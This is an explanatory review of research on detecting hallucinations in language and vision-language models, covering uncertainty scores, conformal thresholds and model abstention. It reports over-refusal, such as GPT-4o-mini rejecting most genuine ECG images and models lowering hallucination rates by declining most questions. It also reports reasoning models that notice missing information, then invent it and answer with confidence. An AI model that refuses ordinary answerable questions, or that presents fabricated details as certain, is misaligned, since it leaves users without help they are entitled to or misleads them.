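Training a model to follow instructions seems to make confident errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, trained only to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version, which is the version people use. They counted an error as confident if the answer's average token probability was at least 0.95. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruction-tuned models. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but without it these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

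In these results, the same threshold gives a higher error rate on instruction-tuned models than on base models. If a developer accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.95, between 3% and 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong on the base models, but 11% to 26% would be wrong on the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models would, however, answer more questions (31% instead of 9% for Qwen3-8B).

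Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to each question with a confident error, and in 68% of cases the model repeated the same false answer. They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Repeated errors alone cannot explain such a large fall across all answers, because confident errors made up only 5% to 16% of the instruction-tuned models' mistakes. Either semantic entropy also got worse at finding ordinary errors, or the 0.51 was computed mainly on confident answers. In both cases, no threshold on semantic entropy would catch the repeated errors.

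### When the inputs change

A threshold can fail even if the score ranks answers as well as before. Suppose a new phone camera or a change in the prompt raises every score in the illustration by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays at 0.69, but the old threshold now flags 174 correct answers instead of 80. If every score falls by the same amount, the system catches 28 errors instead of 56.

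Bakman and colleagues saw this kind of failure on text, where thresholds set on one kind of question often missed their target on another. The table adds results for other scores and models, giving the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of wrong trivia answers a threshold was meant to catch and the share it caught.

| Score and model | Threshold set on trivia | Set on search-engine questions | Set on school mathematics |
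|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| DegMat, Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Stated confidence, Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| LARS, GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 12.5 | 28.9 |

LARS is a small network trained to predict errors from the question, the answer and its token probabilities. The gap stayed below 10 points in every setting for four of the 19 scores tested, including semantic entropy. This is a reason to prefer semantic entropy for a system whose questions will vary, but the gap measures only how well the threshold carries over, not how many errors the score can find.

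A developer can run the same check on images with a perturbation sweep. The developer sets the threshold on clean photographs, applies it to each kind of damage, and records the false alarms and missed errors separately. If the threshold works for noise but misses most errors under blur, an average over all the damage would hide the problem.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on the average error rate. A simple version limits the share of questions to which the system shows a wrong answer. The developer collects n questions with known answers and finds the most permissive threshold that satisfies

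(n · R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R is the share of those questions that would get a wrong answer, and α is the limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong. With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 99 wrong answers.

The guarantee does not improve the score. In the illustration with an AUROC of 0.69, meeting this limit would require flagging 101 wrong answers and about 196 right ones. Of the remaining answers, 14% would still be wrong, because the 10% limit applies to all questions asked, not only those answered.

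*IntroConformal* (2026) applies a similar idea to descriptions of images. It splits each description into claims and removes the doubtful ones, so that the expected share of false claims among those kept stays below a chosen limit. The method counts the share as zero if no claims are left, so a system could meet the limit by removing everything. According to *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), a model that refuses four out of five questions "is of limited use", no matter how reliable its other answers are.

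All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. Roughly, they must come from the same source. The assumption fails if a developer calibrates on clear photographs and users send blurred ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that such a shift "nullifies" the guarantee. One version of the method in that paper still gave fairly reliable confidence values when the language or subject changed, but another did worse than raw token probabilities on new kinds of mathematics. A method can therefore still perform well after a shift, but the developer has to test whether it does.

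Adding blurred photographs to the calibration set helps only if their share there matches their share among the photographs users send. Suppose 10% of the photographs are blurred, and the system gives wrong answers to 5% of questions about clear photographs and 55% of questions about blurred ones. The average error rate is 0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 55% = 10%, so the system meets the limit even though it gets more than half of the questions about blurred photographs wrong. If the share of blurred photographs rises to 20%, the average rises to 15% and the system exceeds the limit.

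Another problem with using a sweep as calibration data is that it contains many versions of the same photograph. Twenty altered versions of each of 150 photographs make 3,000 examples, but they are not independent, so n for the guarantee is closer to 150.

Changing the input after calibration can also break the guarantee. *Look Again Before You Abstain* tests a system that examines the image again when it is unsure of a claim, instead of dropping the claim. This let the system keep more claims, but the second look changed the distribution of scores. As a result, the simple version broke the promised limit in almost every random split of the data. The remedy is to apply the same fixed procedure to the calibration images, with a rule for when to look again that does not depend on the calibration sample. Likewise, the developer of an app that asks users to retake blurred photographs would have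 to calibrate on photographs that went through the same process.

### Letting the model refuse

A developer can also tell the model to refuse when it is unsure, instead of using a score. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested this on six VLMs in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, later revised as *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026). The models had to sort images into given categories or reply "unknown".

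One test used 3,000 everyday photographs, of which 1,200 showed something outside the ten available categories. Another used 1,000 heartbeat recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) and 500 images of random lines. In the table, precision is the share of rejected images that did not belong, and recall is the share of such images that the model rejected.

| Model | Photographs, precision / recall | ECGs, precision / recall |
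|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.31 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.96 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.99 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.40 / 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.36 / 1.00 |

On photographs, the newer and larger models rejected nearly all the images that did not belong and few that did. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini rejected every image of random lines, but its precision of 0.36 means it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings. Rejecting every image would have given a precision of 0.33.

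Wang and Nalisnick also asked the models to classify 1,000 photographs damaged by noise, blur or pixelation. When allowed to refuse, the models rejected more images as the damage increased, and they were much more accurate on the images they classified than when they could not refuse. Allowing refusals helped only slightly on pictures of galaxies, even though the models became less accurate as human annotators disagreed more about a galaxy's shape.

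Wang and Nalisnick measured uncertainty by having each model write 20 captions for an image and scoring how much the captions differed in meaning. For the damaged photographs, the captions varied more as the damage increased, and they varied more for images that the model rejected. For the galaxies, the variation did not change with how much people disagreed. If a score doesn't respond to inputs that people find ambiguous, a developer can't count on the model to refuse them reliably either. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their task, choosing among a few broad categories, is easier than answering open questions.

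For text, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For some of the mathematics and science questions, *AbstentionBench* deletes the background information and keeps only the final question, much as VLM-UQBench removes evidence from an image.

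They tested 20 models and measured the share of such questions on which each model held back. That share ranged from nearly 100% on one dataset to nearly zero on another, and increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models trained to reason at length held back 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Instructions describing when to refuse helped both kinds of model but did not solve the problem. A language model judged whether each answer counted as a refusal and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not be real.

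The reasoning models often wrote that something was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved but often fail to refuse. This supports using scores based on internal states, which might catch cases where the final answer shows no doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues did not test such scores.

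### Cost and the choice of action

Agreement scores require the model to generate extra answers to every question. With ten samples per question, the system in the illustration would generate 10,000 extra answers to catch 56 errors, or about 180 for each error caught, and users would have to wait for the result. On the CLEVR scenes, token probabilities predicted new hallucinations about as well as the agreement scores did, without any extra answers. A developer with an open model should therefore start with token probabilities and add sampling only if agreement scores clearly do better on the system's own questions.

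A flag also does not show whether the system should request a new image or a clearer question, or defer to a person. Wang and colleagues compare each source of uncertainty only with clean inputs and do not test whether a score can distinguish between the sources. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy is high for both poor images and poor questions, so a high value does not show whether the image or the question is the problem.

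Combining scores might help distinguish a poor image from an ambiguous question. On the same model, semantic entropy detected both poor images and cross-modal items, while BICR detected only the poor images. High semantic entropy with a normal BICR score could therefore point to an ambiguous question. Nobody has tested this, and the pattern did not hold on Gemma. For now, checking the photograph's sharpness separately is a simpler way to decide whether to ask for another one.

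### Where a weak score is still useful

The same AUROC of 0.69 looks better when people review some of the answers. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 100 of the 1,000 answers. A random selection would contain about 20 errors, while the 100 answers with the highest uncertainty scores would contain about 44. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top 100 would contain about 72. Ranking needs no fixed threshold, so it still works if all the scores drift up or down together. The reviewer should also check some randomly chosen low-scoring answers, because errors with low uncertainty scores will never reach the top of the list.

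Filtering can also make sense where withholding a right answer does little harm. An app that suggests captions for a photo album, for example, can drop the least certain tenth. Filtering is harder to justify when users will rely on every answer that gets through. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an article for clinicians, calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate" in clinical work, as one of several layers of protection. The results on confident errors are a reason not to use it as the only layer. So are the tests by Fazla and colleagues, in which uncertainty on medical images often failed to rise when accuracy fell.

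Additional checks help most if they fail on different answers. Suppose a second check catches half of the 144 errors that the score missed and wrongly flags 10% of the remaining right answers. That leaves 72 wrong and 648 right answers, an error rate of 10%. If the second check is another agreement score from the same model, it will probably miss many of the same errors, so the gain will be smaller. Checking the answer against retrieved documents or with a different model uses new information. Combining scores from one model can still be worthwhile, since Bakman and colleagues found that averaging several noticeably improved the ranking.

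### Evidence on the strongest current models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether uncertainty scores predict hallucinations in Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. The most recent models in VLM-UQBench are one generation older, and *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (August 2026) includes results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older still.

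The evidence on the newest models covers how often they answer wrongly and how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong guesses, but its current version does not penalise refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of current results, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon as the models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. A model can also get a low rate by refusing most questions, which may be why the small model LFM3-1.7B comes next, at 8%.

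If a model already declines most of the questions it would get wrong, an uncertainty score has fewer errors to find, and the remaining ones may be those the model makes confidently. The strongest models still make some errors that vary between runs. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. Sampling could catch an answer that is wrong only some of the time, but the test does not measure whether any uncertainty score catches such answers. A developer who wants to use a score with one of these models will have to run the sweep on that model and count the errors the score misses.
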